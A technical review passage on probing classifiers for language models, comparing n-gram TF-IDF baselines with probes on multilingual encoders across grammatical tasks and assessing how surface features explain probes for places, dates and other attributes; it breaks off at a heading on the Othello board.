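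Related word forms share many character n-grams. "Vanished" contains 18 strings of two to four letters, and it shares 12 of them with "vanish" and 12 with "finished". A classifier trained to predict topic can put weight on strings like "van", while one trained to predict verb tense can use strings like "hed". Spaces count as characters too, so "ed" followed by a space marks the end of a word and does not occur in "medal". Misspelled words also keep some of their character n-grams. An older edition of scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* compares "words" with the typo "wprds", which don't match as whole words but share four of eight character-pair features. The library has one option that keeps n-grams inside word boundaries and another that lets them cross, so that "jumpy fox" also yields "y fox".

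Sub-word pieces are usually longer than characters and shorter than rare words. They are useful for a baseline mainly because the model under study takes the same pieces as input. If a classifier counts multilingual BERT's own pieces, any difference in performance between it and a probe on multilingual BERT cannot be due to how the text is split.

*RuSentEval* (Mikhailov, Taktasheva and colleagues, 2021), a suite of 14 probing tasks for Russian, calls the pieces from multilingual BERT's tokenizer "BPE tokens", but most descriptions of BERT call the tokenizer *WordPiece*. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often. WordPiece also merges neighbours, but it favours pairs whose parts seldom occur apart.

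Suppose a text contains "e" 10,000 times, "d" 3,000 times and "ed" 900 times, as well as "q" 200 times, "u" 2,500 times and "qu" 200 times. BPE merges "ed" before "qu" because "ed" is more frequent. WordPiece divides each pair's count by the product of its parts' counts. This gives 0.00003 for "ed" and 0.0004 for "qu", so it merges "qu" first.

*SentencePiece* is a software tool that can train either a BPE vocabulary or a "unigram" model, so its name alone doesn't identify the method used. The unigram method, which XLM-R's tokenizer uses, starts with a large set of candidate pieces and discards the least useful ones. For comparison with a probe, the training method matters less than whether the baseline uses the same tokenizer as the model. The SentencePiece baseline in *RuSentEval* shares its tokenizer with two of the five encoders, XLM-R and the smaller MiniLM.

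### Recipes from published studies

Four studies that compare probes with n-grams show how much the setups vary. *RuSentEval* probes for properties such as sentence length, tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, in Russian and English. *Morph Call* (Mikhailov, Serikov and Artemova, 2021) covers 46 tasks on word forms and grammatical errors in English, French, German and Russian. The two more recent studies deal with language models that generate text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) probes for whether a model is about to refuse a question or make up an answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) probes for whether a person or an AI wrote a German text.

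| Study | N-grams with TF-IDF weights | Other baselines |
|---|---|---|
| *RuSentEval* | 1-4-grams of characters, BPE tokens or SentencePiece tokens; the top 150,000 of each | Average fastText vectors |
| *Morph Call* | 1-4-grams of the same three units | Average fastText vectors; length in characters |
| Kazei | Word 1-2-grams in at least 2 questions and at most 95% of them | Eight numbers, such as length and year; the same plus topic; the same plus expected difficulty |
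| Laubrock | Character 2-4-grams; separately, word 1-2-grams | 14 text statistics; average input embeddings |

The same range of n covers different amounts of text depending on the unit. Four sub-word pieces may cover four short words or a single long one, while four characters are shorter than most words. Neither *RuSentEval* nor *Morph Call* includes a whole-word baseline. Their character baselines can identify a long word only from its fragments, and their sub-word baselines can include a whole word only if it splits into at most four pieces.

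Limits on the vocabulary also change what a classifier can learn. In the four film reviews, Kazei's frequency cut-offs would remove "the" and "was", which occur in all four, and "clever" and "superb", which occur in one each. Only "plot", "acting" and "dull" would remain of the seven single words, and the classifier could recognise a positive review only by the absence of "dull". In a dataset of realistic size, the lower cut-off mostly removes names and typos. *RuSentEval* limits the number of features instead. The corresponding setting in scikit-learn keeps the n-grams with the highest total counts, so it also discards rare strings first.

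Kazei's recipe also replaces each count c with 1 + ln(c), so a word that occurs ten times in a question counts as 3.3 rather than 10. This makes little difference for short questions, where few words repeat. TF-IDF values are noisy for very short texts, so the scikit-learn guide suggests that recording only whether a word is present may work better.

Laubrock's use of both character and word n-grams makes sense for a task that depends on style. Students in that study read some of the AI-written newspaper articles and listed features that looked artificial, including dashes, lists of exactly three items, and paragraphs of uniform length. With scikit-learn's defaults, character n-grams would include the dashes but word n-grams would not. Neither would capture the number of items in a list or the relative lengths of paragraphs.

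### What n-gram counts leave out

An n-gram captures word order only within its n words. The user guide gives the example of "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?", which contain the same words. A classifier on single words receives the same vector for both, so it can't tell the statement from the question. Adding 2-grams solves this, because only the question contains "is this".

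Longer n-grams do not remove the problem, though. Consider these two sentences:

- The dog chased the cat and the bird.
- The cat and the dog chased the bird.

"The dog chased the cat and the bird" and "The cat and the dog chased the bird" describe different events, but they contain the same words, the same seven pairs of neighbouring words ("the dog", "dog chased", "chased the", "the cat", "cat and", "and the" and "the bird"), and the same character strings up to length four. A text affects the score w·x + b only through its vector x, so two texts with identical n-gram counts receive the same score, whatever weights the classifier has learned. More training data therefore cannot help either of Laubrock's n-gram baselines tell these sentences apart. Runs of three words do separate them, since only the first contains "chased the cat", but one can construct similar pairs for any n by repeating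 a longer phrase in place of "the".

**Agreement between distant words.** *Morph Call* includes sentences with errors such as "It make a huge difference". Here, the pair "it make" is enough to detect the mistake, provided that it also occurs in the training texts. The task is harder when other words separate the subject and the verb:

- The label on the jars was faded. (correct)
- The labels on the jars were faded. (correct)
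- The label on the jars were faded. (incorrect)
- The labels on the jars was faded. (incorrect)

The span from "label" to "was" is five words long, so no run of up to four words contains both. Together, the two correct sentences contain exactly the same n-grams as the two incorrect ones. If these four sentences are the training set, the n-grams in each are also equally common, so all four vectors have the same length before scaling. A linear classifier adds up weights, so the scores of the two correct sentences must have the same sum as the scores of the two incorrect ones. To classify all four correctly, the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible, so the classifier can get at most three right.

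The limitation comes partly from the linear classifier. *RuSentEval* also uses a classifier with a hidden layer of 250 units, which can respond to the combination of "label" and "were" even when they are far apart. But the counts don't record which noun is the subject, so this classifier could not distinguish "The label on the jars was faded" from a sentence with the same n-grams in which "jars" was the subject.

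**Words absent from training.** In the user guide's example, the sentence "Something completely new." contains no word from the training texts, so its vector is all zeros. Every such sentence gets the same score, b. More often, only some of a sentence's words are missing from the training texts, which can be just as harmful. The classifier trained on the four film reviews has no weight for "ending" or "tedious", so it scores "The ending was tedious" as if it were "the was" and gives it a 51% probability of being positive.

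Character n-grams help a classifier handle new forms of words that appeared in its training data. If it was trained on "dull", it can use the n-grams that "dullest" shares with that word. Training on "dull" doesn't help it with "tedious", because the two words share no string of two or more letters.

Words missing from the training texts also limit how well an n-gram classifier can judge facts. Laubrock also probes for the truth of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and keeps the true and false versions of each statement together when dividing the data into training and test sets. The name "Bokaro" may therefore not appear in the training texts. If statements with "India" were true more often than others, an n-gram classifier could learn that, but it would have no information about where Bokaro is.

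Scaling every vector to the same length removes much of the information about how long a text is. In an example from the user guide with a three-word vocabulary, three documents contain only the first word, repeated two, three and four times. After scaling, all three have the vector (1, 0, 0). Similarly, a classifier that uses single words can't distinguish the review "Dull." from "Dull, dull, dull."

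Some information about length remains. A long text usually contains more different words, which makes each entry smaller. Every entry is 1/√4 = 0.50 in a text of four equally rare words, each used once, and 1/√25 = 0.20 in a text of 25 such words. A classifier could therefore roughly estimate length from the entry of a word that occurs in nearly every text.

When length might predict the label, a classifier that uses length directly is a safer baseline. *Morph Call* trains a separate classifier on the number of characters. Kazei uses eight numbers, including the length of the question in characters and in words, the year it mentions, and the number of digits and capitalised words. On four of Kazei's six prediction tasks, a classifier using only these numbers was more accurate than the one with n-grams. Laubrock uses 14 statistics, including text length, average word and sentence length, and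 punctuation. For chat messages, where the human and AI texts differed considerably in length, Laubrock also removed the length cue by cutting every message to its first 25 words and discarding shorter ones.

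## On which grammatical tasks do n-grams match multilingual encoders?

N-gram classifiers do about as well as probes on grammatical tasks where a word ending or a function word indicates the label, but much worse when the label depends on word order or on a relation between words. The evidence comes from three collections of tasks published between 2018 and 2021, when researchers moved from probing LSTMs to probing multilingual encoders such as multilingual BERT and XLM-R.

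### Ten English tasks from 2018

Conneau and colleagues compared their probes with two TF-IDF classifiers, one using single words and the other also using pairs of neighbouring words. Both used Naive Bayes, which estimates from the training texts how typical each word is of each class and combines these estimates as if words occurred independently. The table shows their accuracy in percent, along with that of a classifier on averaged fastText vectors and a probe on an LSTM trained to translate English into French.

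| Task | Classes | Single words | Word pairs | fastText average | Translation LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 1,000 | 97.8 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 58.3 |
| Sentence length | 6 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 66.6 | 80.1 |
| Tense of the main verb | 2 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 2 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 82.1 | 90.3 |
| Number of the object | 2 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 89.1 |
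| Sequence of top-level phrases | 20 | 41.9 | 53.0 | 68.1 | 81.9 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 8 | 24.1 | 24.6 | 37.1 | 51.7 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 2 | 49.5 | 63.8 | 50.8 | 73.7 |
| Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | 2 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 54.2 | 73.2 |
| Whether two clauses have swapped places | 2 | 50.5 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 75.4 |

The n-grams beat the encoders only on the first task, Word Content, where a list of word counts already contains the answer. An encoder has to fit the whole sentence into one vector, and the best one in the study reached only 88.8%. Conneau and colleagues found that encoders that did well on Word Content also tended to do well on every practical task they tried, from classifying sentiment to detecting paraphrases. They conclude that knowing which words a sentence contains "can get you a long way".

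The result for tense is more surprising. As with subject nouns, no main verb appears in more than one set, so a classifier can't rely on having learned that "knew" is in the past tense. But most sentences with several verbs use the same tense throughout. In "She knew that he lied", a classifier that has never seen "knew" can still use "lied". "Lied" was one of the strongest cues for the past tense, along with "sensed" and "announced". Cues for the present included "uses", "chuckles" and "frowns".

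Conneau and colleagues found that in 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb has the same tense as most verbs in the sentence. A classifier that detected the tense of every verb but could not identify the main one could therefore score about 95%. This also explains why averaged fastText vectors, which contain no information about word order, nearly equal the translation LSTM on tense (89.1% against 89.5%).

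Redundancy explains less of the results for number. The subject's number matches the most common number in the sentence in only 75.9% of cases, and the object's in 78.7%. The translation LSTM scored over 10 points above both figures, so it must capture more than a count of singular and plural nouns. The fastText average, at 82.1%, also exceeds the 75.9% for subjects, perhaps because verbs like "were" reveal a plural subject.

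The last three tasks use sentences that the researchers altered. Single words can't reveal that two adjacent words were swapped, but word pairs help a little, since "What you are doing out there?" contains the unusual sequence "what you are". For the replaced-word task, the researchers chose replacements that form pairs about as frequent as the original ones. For example, "spoonful" replaces "ploy" in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful". No replacement word appears in more than one set. The n-gram classifiers scored well below chance on this task, which means that the cues they learned in training tended to predict the wrong label in the test set.

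An LSTM with random weights again did well, scoring 73.3% on replaced words, slightly more than the same architecture trained on translation. Conneau and colleagues compared its answers with human judgments and found that it classified 83% of the sentences as altered, although only about half were.

### Fourteen Russian tasks in *RuSentEval*

Mikhailov and colleagues adapted this design to Russian in *RuSentEval*. They took sentences of 5 to 25 tokens from Wikipedia and news sites and labelled them with an automatic parser. Each of the 14 tasks has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

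Russian has freer word order than English and many more word endings, so some tasks needed changes. Swapping two neighbouring words usually produces an error in English, but the result is often acceptable in Russian. Mikhailov and colleagues criticise an earlier Russian version of the word-swap task, from *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020), because it labels some acceptable sentences as errors. Their own version swaps words only in patterns where the swap breaks the grammar, such as turning "v shkolu" ("to school") into "shkolu v".

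The study probes the following encoders, each with 12 layers:

- **Multilingual BERT**, trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles in 104 languages.
- **XLM-R**, trained in a similar way on web pages in 100 languages.
- **MiniLM**, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one.
- **LaBSE**, trained partly on pairs of translated sentences.
- **M-BART**, a model that reconstructs damaged text, of which the study uses only the encoder.

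Each probe received the average of a sentence's hidden states at one layer. The next table compares character n-grams, the strongest of the three n-gram baselines, with the best linear probe across all encoders and layers. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column shows the probe's lead in percentage points.

| Russian task | Character n-grams | Best linear probe | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice of the main verb | 78.2 | 77.7 | −0.5 |
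| Gender of the object | 71.0 | 71.8 | 0.8 |
| Tense of the main verb | 97.7 | 99.8 | 2.1 |
| Conjunction type (coordination or subordination) | 96.9 | 99.3 | 2.4 |
| Number of the subject | 90.4 | 94.9 | 4.5 |
| Gender of the subject | 74.4 | 79.4 | 5.0 |
| Number of the object | 76.4 | 83.7 | 7.3 |
| Gapping (omission of a repeated verb) | 82.7 | 94.1 | 11.4 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 32.7 | 46.5 | 13.8 |
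| Aspect of the main verb | 80.7 | 95.9 | 15.2 |
| Impersonal sentence (no grammatical subject) | 69.4 | 92.6 | 23.2 |
| Sentence length | 64.0 | 96.2 | 32.2 |
| Word-order shift | 53.0 | 86.9 | 33.9 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 49.2 | 88.0 | 38.8 |

With 10,000 test sentences, an accuracy of around 75% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the differences for voice and object gender could be chance, and these two tasks are ties. The scores for tense and conjunction type are also close, but these tasks are not ties. On tense, the n-grams make about 230 errors in 10,000 sentences and the best probe makes about 20. The n-grams nearly match the probe's overall accuracy, but the probe correctly classifies most of the sentences they get wrong. Garg's normalised score U, which is 0 at the n-gram score and 1 at 100% accuracy, is 0.91 for tense and −0.02 for voice.

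### Tasks that endings and function words give away

**Tense.** Russian past-tense verbs normally end in "-l", "-la", "-lo" or "-li", as in "spal" ("slept") and "byl" ("was"). Present-tense verbs have different endings, such as "-yut" in "poluchayut" ("receive"). A character n-gram classifier can detect these endings even in verbs that were not in its training data.

In the conjunction type task, a classifier must decide whether a sentence joins its clauses by coordination, as with "and", or by subordination, as with "that". The label of "On otmetil, chto podobnyye progulki nebezopasny" ("He noted that such walks are unsafe") depends on "chto" ("that"). Such words are few and very common, so even a simple classifier has many examples of each to learn from.

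On Russian voice, the n-gram classifier scored 78.2%, while all five encoders did worse with linear probes, scoring between 71.4% and 77.7%. Many Russian passives end in "-sya", like "nazyvayetsya" ("is named"), but so do many verbs that aren't passive, such as "zanimat'sya" ("to occupy oneself"). The ending may also belong to a verb other than the main one. This ambiguity may be why the n-grams didn't score higher.

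A non-linear probe breaks the tie on voice, but only M-BART beat the n-grams. It reached 82.2%, while the same type of classifier got 78.5% on character n-grams and 78.4% on XLM-R, the next-best encoder. M-BART's best result came from its first layer, where hidden states are still close to the input, so its advantage probably has little to do with sentence structure. The experiment doesn't show where the advantage comes from.

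**Gender of the object.** In "Rossiyskiy duet dopustil odnu oshibku" ("The Russian duo made one mistake"), the object "odnu oshibku" is feminine, and both words end in "-u". Other words in a sentence have gender endings too, and n-gram counts don't show which noun is the object. Probes on averaged hidden states don't overcome this difficulty either, since they and the n-gram classifiers both score about 71%.

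Subject gender and both number tasks have similar cues. Russian adjectives and verbs often agree with a noun, so the same information appears in several endings. The n-grams score 4.5 to 7.3 points below the best probes on these tasks, but averaged fastText vectors score almost as high as the probes.

| Russian task | Character n-grams | fastText average | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the subject | 90.4 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
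| Gender of the subject | 74.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Number of the object | 76.4 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Aspect of the main verb | 80.7 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

These averages contain no context or word order, so better information about individual words can by itself explain the probes' lead over n-grams on subject number.

The same goes for much of the lead on aspect, which distinguishes completed actions from ongoing or repeated ones. Russian has no single ending for aspect. *Ob"yasnil* (completed) and *ob"yasnyal* (ongoing) both mean "explained" and differ in the stem, while other verbs mark aspect with a prefix, so a classifier has to learn the aspect of many verbs individually. FastText vectors, which are trained on a large collection of Russian text, seem to provide most of this knowledge.

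### Tasks that depend on order or structure

**Word-order shift.** Changing "v shkolu" to "shkolu v" leaves every n-gram inside the two words intact. Only the few n-grams that cross a space change, and each of those includes at most three letters from the two words. The n-gram classifier scores 53.0%, barely better than guessing. Averaged FastText vectors give 53.2%, while a probe of XLM-R's ninth layer reaches 86.9%. This is the strongest evidence in the study that probes can use information about sentences that is missing from counts of short strings.

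**Impersonal sentences.** The Russian sentence "bylo sovershenno tikho" ("it was absolutely quiet") has no word for "it". The label depends on whether the main clause lacks a subject, but n-grams record only what is present in the sentence as a whole. A verb form like "bylo" is a weak cue because it also occurs with ordinary neuter subjects. The fastText average reaches 78.7%, nine points above the n-grams but well below the best probe.

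A syntax tree divides a sentence into phrases within phrases, and its depth is the length of the longest path from the top to a word. Mikhailov and colleagues chose sentences in which depth does not simply follow sentence length. The n-gram classifier scores 32.7%, slightly below the 32.9% it would get by always naming the most common depth, so it has learned nothing useful about depth, even though guessing among the five classes would give only 20%. The best probe's 46.5% is higher but still modest.

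Gapping falls in between. A gapped sentence leaves out a repeated verb in its second clause, as in "Ya yezdila dvazhdy, sestra – trizhdy" ("I went twice, my sister three times"), where a dash marks the missing verb. Character n-grams can capture this dash, which may explain how they reach 82.7% on a task about sentence structure. XLM-R reaches 94.1%, which suggests that its hidden states contain a more reliable cue than punctuation.

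Character n-grams fall far behind on sentence length and word content for a different reason, which is how the baseline represents a text. Both answers can be read directly from the text. In the English study, a classifier given only the length of each sentence scored 100% on the length task.

### The English tasks again

Mikhailov and colleagues also ran their encoders and baselines on the ten English datasets from 2018. The next table adds results from the better of the two word-based classifiers in the original study.

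| English task | Best word TF-IDF, 2018 | Character n-grams, 2021 | Best linear probe, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words | 97.8 | 47.3 | 93.8 |
| Tense | 77.7 | 84.2 | 89.1 |
| Number of the object | 65.4 | 79.4 | 86.2 |
| Number of the subject | 69.1 | 79.2 | 90.7 |
| Replaced word | 39.9 | 49.9 | 62.3 |
| Swapped clauses | 55.7 | 54.9 | 69.4 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 24.6 | 28.3 | 42.7 |
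| Sequence of top-level phrases | 53.0 | 58.3 | 88.0 |
| Swapped neighbours | 63.8 | 51.1 | 85.7 |
| Sentence length | 23.0 | 54.1 | 97.3 |

The 88.0% reported for multilingual BERT on top-level phrases may be a misprint. The other four encoders scored between 76.5% and 79.9%, and a non-linear probe on multilingual BERT scored only 82.0%.

Two baselines trained on the same sentences can lead to opposite conclusions. On the word-content task, probes beat the character-based baseline from 2021 by more than 46 points, but the word-based classifier from 2018 beats every probe. The word-based classifier also detects swapped adjacent words better than the character-based one, because it counts pairs of words.

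On tense and number, the character baseline scores 6 to 14 points higher than the word baseline. One reason could be that the main verbs, subjects and objects in the English test sentences never appear in the same role in the training sentences. This favours characters, because endings like "-ed" can still be recognised. However, the two baselines also used different classifiers, which can affect the results. Eger and colleagues probed seven sentence encoders with four types of classifier and six sizes of training set. The encoders' scores at one size correlated with their scores at another at about 0.6 on average for Naive Bayes, and above 0.8 for the other three types, including logistic regression.

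Word content is the only English task on which n-grams tie with probes. The next closest is tense, where the probe leads by 4.9 points. Differences between the languages probably contribute to this. English past-tense verbs are often irregular, and "-ed" also occurs in passives and in adjectives like "tired". Noisier labels may also contribute. In a hand check by Conneau and colleagues, 15% of the parser's tense labels were wrong, and even a perfect model of English tense would not reproduce those errors.

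The Russian and English datasets also separate training from test material differently. *RuSentEval* does not allow the same sentence in two sets, but it describes no such rule for the main verbs and nouns. If those words recur across sets, a Russian n-gram classifier could learn the gender or voice of individual words, which the English design prevents.

### *Morph Call*: word forms and errors in four languages

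Mikhailov and colleagues turned to smaller units in *Morph Call*. Its 46 tasks use sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts. The study compares multilingual BERT, XLM-R and MiniLM with DistilBERT, a six-layer model trained to imitate multilingual BERT. It reports AUROC instead of accuracy and averages the probes' scores over all layers, so the reported scores are lower than the best layer's.

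In one group of tasks, the goal is to predict whether a word has a certain grammatical feature at all. In "Chasy ostanovilis' cherez mesyats" ("The clock stopped in a month"), "ostanovilis'" ("stopped") has number because it is plural, while the preposition "cherez" ("in") has none. The probe receives the word's hidden states from the full sentence, and the n-gram classifier receives only the word. Each cell below gives the AUROC for character n-grams, followed by the AUROC for multilingual BERT.

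| Feature | Russian | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.94 |
| Case | 0.97 / 0.98 | not tested | 0.92 / 0.89 | not tested |
| Person | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.96 / 0.96 | not tested | 0.86 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.92 |

The n-gram baselines, including those that count sub-word pieces, score between 0.86 and 0.98, and the encoders score between 0.89 and 0.99. Context adds little because these tasks mostly require telling types of words apart. Prepositions and conjunctions form a short list, and Russian nouns and verbs have recognisable endings. Even word length in characters gives an AUROC of 0.78 for grammatical number in Russian, since words without number tend to be short. The probes have their largest advantage on gender in German and French, where a noun's form is often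 a poor guide to its gender. *Morph Call* also includes a much harder version of these tasks that hides the word itself.

The n-grams' lead on German case and number is small and partly due to the averaging over layers. It also shrinks or disappears when the encoder has relevant training. XLM-R fine-tuned to label parts of speech averaged 0.93 on German case and 0.95 on German number, compared with 0.92 and 0.95 for the character n-grams.

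A second group of tasks involves detecting whether a program has introduced an error into a sentence. The next table compares the best of the three n-gram baselines with the range of scores from the four encoders, again as AUROC.

| Error | Language | Best n-gram baseline | Encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing articles | English | 0.99 | 0.97–0.98 |
| | German | 0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |
| | French | 0.97 | 0.95–0.97 |
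| Missing stop words | English | 0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |
| | Russian | 0.96 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Wrong number on "this" or "these" | German | 0.72 | 0.63–0.73 |
| Wrong person on the verb | Russian | 0.81 | 0.77–0.86 |
| Wrong case on the subject | Russian | 0.67 | 0.72–0.82 |
| Wrong gender on the verb | Russian | 0.62 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Wrong number on the verb | Russian | 0.64 | 0.64–0.75 |
| | German | 0.60 | 0.67–0.77 |
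| | French | 0.64 | 0.67–0.76 |
| | English | 0.49 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Wrong number on the subject | Russian | 0.55 | 0.63–0.76 |
| | German | 0.48 | 0.60–0.72 |
| | French | 0.60 | 0.63–0.71 |
| | English | 0.43 | 0.51–0.53 |

On the tasks with missing words, the n-grams tie with the probes, which score around 0.97. Mikhailov and colleagues attribute this to the program deleting words from a short list. Every original sentence in the article task contains at least one article, and if the program has removed them all, any remaining "the" proves that the sentence is intact. A classifier can therefore do well by giving articles a large weight, without the knowledge of syntax needed to detect where one is missing. Sentence length alone gives only 0.52 to 0.56 on this task, so the difference in length between the two versions doesn't explain the high scores.

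Agreement errors depend on how words combine. In "The girls has either pink or brown", a sentence from the study, neither "girls" nor "has" is wrong on its own. An n-gram that covers both words would help, but the Russian subject-number task has only about 9,300 training sentences, so most subject-verb pairs in the test set will be new. The three n-gram baselines scored 0.54 or 0.55 on that task. All four encoders did better, with XLM-R at 0.76 and DistilBERT at 0.63.

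Some inflection errors are easier for n-grams to detect, probably because the conflict is local or the wrong form is unusual. The German task changes "dieser Technik" ("this technique") to "diesen Technik", so the conflicting words are adjacent. The best n-gram baseline scores 0.72, beating every encoder except XLM-R. The Russian task on verb person changes "Ya poedu" ("I will go") by giving the verb the ending for "you". Second-person verbs are rare in many kinds of written text, so the ending alone may suggest an error.

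The English agreement results are weak evidence because the test sets are small. The subject-number task has 471 training sentences and only 60 test sentences, so guessing would often give an AUROC between 0.35 and 0.65. The n-gram classifiers scored 0.35 to 0.43 and the encoders 0.51 to 0.53, so both may have learned nothing. The test set for the English task with wrong verb forms is also small, at 142 sentences.

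### Are sub-word features enough?

*RuSentEval* concludes from the strong baselines that most of the tasks it calls semantic, such as tense, number and gender, can be solved using sub-word features that capture vocabulary and word forms. *Morph Call* makes a similar point about features like number and case. The results for character n-grams largely support this, especially in Russian, where word endings contain a lot of grammatical information. Aspect is an exception, and on number and gender the fastText averages are stronger evidence than the n-grams. Sub-word pieces from the encoders' own tokenizers fit the claim poorly, since the two baselines that count them scored only 54% on Russian tense.

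The researchers' choice of sentences also favours word forms. In its semantic tasks, *RuSentEval* leaves out sentences whose target word could belong to more than one part of speech. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also removes cases in which a reader would need context to identify the word. *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) keeps ambiguous forms in its 247 tasks, which cover 42 languages. In "I read your letter yesterday", for example, the tense of "read" is clear from "yesterday" but not from the spelling.

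On these tasks, multilingual BERT and XLM-R did better than a character-level LSTM trained only on the task itself. The LSTM is a stronger baseline than an n-gram classifier because it can use the order of the whole sentence. Acs and colleagues also hid parts of each sentence to see which mattered. Hiding the target word hurt performance most, as one would expect if its form is the main cue. Context also contributed, and in 172 of the 247 tasks the words before the target were more informative than the words after it.

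Probes of newer models score similarly high on word forms. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for inflectional features such as plural and past tense in six languages. Linear probes were 90% to 100% accurate on English words at nearly every layer, and about 80% to 90% accurate on Turkish words. The probes scored 40 to 60 points lower on a control task with random labels, but such a control can't show whether they detect anything beyond the spelling of an ending like "-ed".

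## Do surface features account for published probes of places, game boards, truth and user attributes?

Since 2022, researchers have used probes to support claims that go beyond grammatical properties such as tense and number. Four well-known studies report that language models represent the location of places, the state of a game board, the truth of statements, and the age, gender, education and social class of the user. In the preprint that introduced the floor and headroom, Garg, an independent researcher, also estimates a floor for each of these claims from simple features of the input.

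Surface features account for nearly all the accuracy of the probes for user attributes, and they predict locations within New York City about as well as the probes do. They explain much less of the result for locations worldwide. For the game board, the answer depends on how one labels the discs, and for truth, it depends on which statements are used for testing.

### How Garg estimated the floors

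Garg trained new probes for the game. For the other three studies, Garg compared the published scores with classifiers trained on the released data. These classifiers used character 2-4-gram counts for place names, and TF-IDF weights of character 2-4-grams and word 1-2-grams for statements and conversations. A linear model used these numbers directly. A small neural network and gradient boosting, which sums many small decision trees, used a version compressed to 1,024 numbers per text. The floor was the test score of whichever model did best on validation data.

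The character n-grams of a short name nearly determine its spelling, so a perfect predictor could use them to predict that "Paris" is in France. By the strict definition, the floor and ceiling would then be almost equal. Garg instead estimates how well a classifier can do with the n-grams and the probe's training examples. The headroom above that estimate is what the language model adds, which can be facts from its training or a computation on the input.

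Garg sets the ceiling to 1 in all four cases. The true ceiling is 1 for the game, because the moves determine the board, and 1 is a cautious choice for the other three. Garg treats the values of U as approximate because a stronger classifier might raise the floors.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models place names, such as "Fenway Park" and "Caspian Sea", and trained a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from the hidden state of each name's last token. Three datasets cover places in the world, the United States and New York City. Three more pair historical figures with their dates of death, songs, films and books with their release dates, and New York Times headlines with their publication dates. Each dataset has between about 20,000 and 40,000 entries. They interpret the regressions' high scores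 as evidence that language models learn more than "superficial statistics".

A place's name can reveal a good deal about its location. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed this to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the hidden state of the word "Iowa", but an n-gram regression can still use the letters. It could also learn that places with "shire" in their names tend to be in England.

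Garg confirmed that the n-grams came from exactly the strings the models had received, and repeated one of the published probes as a check, getting an R² of 0.218 against the original 0.219. The table gives R² for the n-grams and the published probes on the smallest and largest Llama-2 models.

| Dataset | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
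| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

For world places, a regression on the spelling of the names reaches an R² of 0.61, two thirds of the 0.91 reached by the probe of the larger model. The probe closes (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 77% of the gap between the spelling regression and a perfect R², so the hidden states make available a lot of information that a regression can't learn from the names.

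A probe could beat a baseline that uses only spelling even if the model doesn't arrange places on a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might represent only which country a place is in, while the probe learns from its training labels where each country lies. Such a probe would put every place at the centre of its country and still beat the baseline easily.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to place the missing countries in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself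 represents space.

For New York City, the claim has little support. The n-gram floor has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the 70B model's score and is above the 7B model's. A linear regression therefore predicts a location less well from the 7B model's hidden state than from the letters in the place's name. Garg suggests that the n-grams do well because many of the names contain a borough or a number.

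Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did comparatively well on this dataset, and suggested that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg replies that larger models could be better at using the same cues. The original test with missing regions fits this explanation. When the probe's training data left out a whole borough, the error was close to random, at 0.43 for the 70B model and 0.47 for the 7B model.

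The results for dates vary for similar reasons. The historical figures died over a span of 3,000 years, and "Blanche of Castile" sounds older than "Carl Sagan". In the headline "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", the words "Socially Distanced" are enough to date it to the pandemic. On headlines, the 7B model's probe recovers only 21% of the headroom.

The floor for songs, films and books is low, probably because Gurnee and Tegmark put all of a creator's works in either the training set or the test set. An n-gram regression can't learn when Stephen King was writing if all his books are in the test set. The probes still reach 0.79 and 0.89, so this is the clearest of the six results in favour of probes. Grouping doesn't always lower the floor. The New York split also keeps locations in the same complex together, such as the buildings of a university, but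 different complexes can still share a borough name.

### The Othello board

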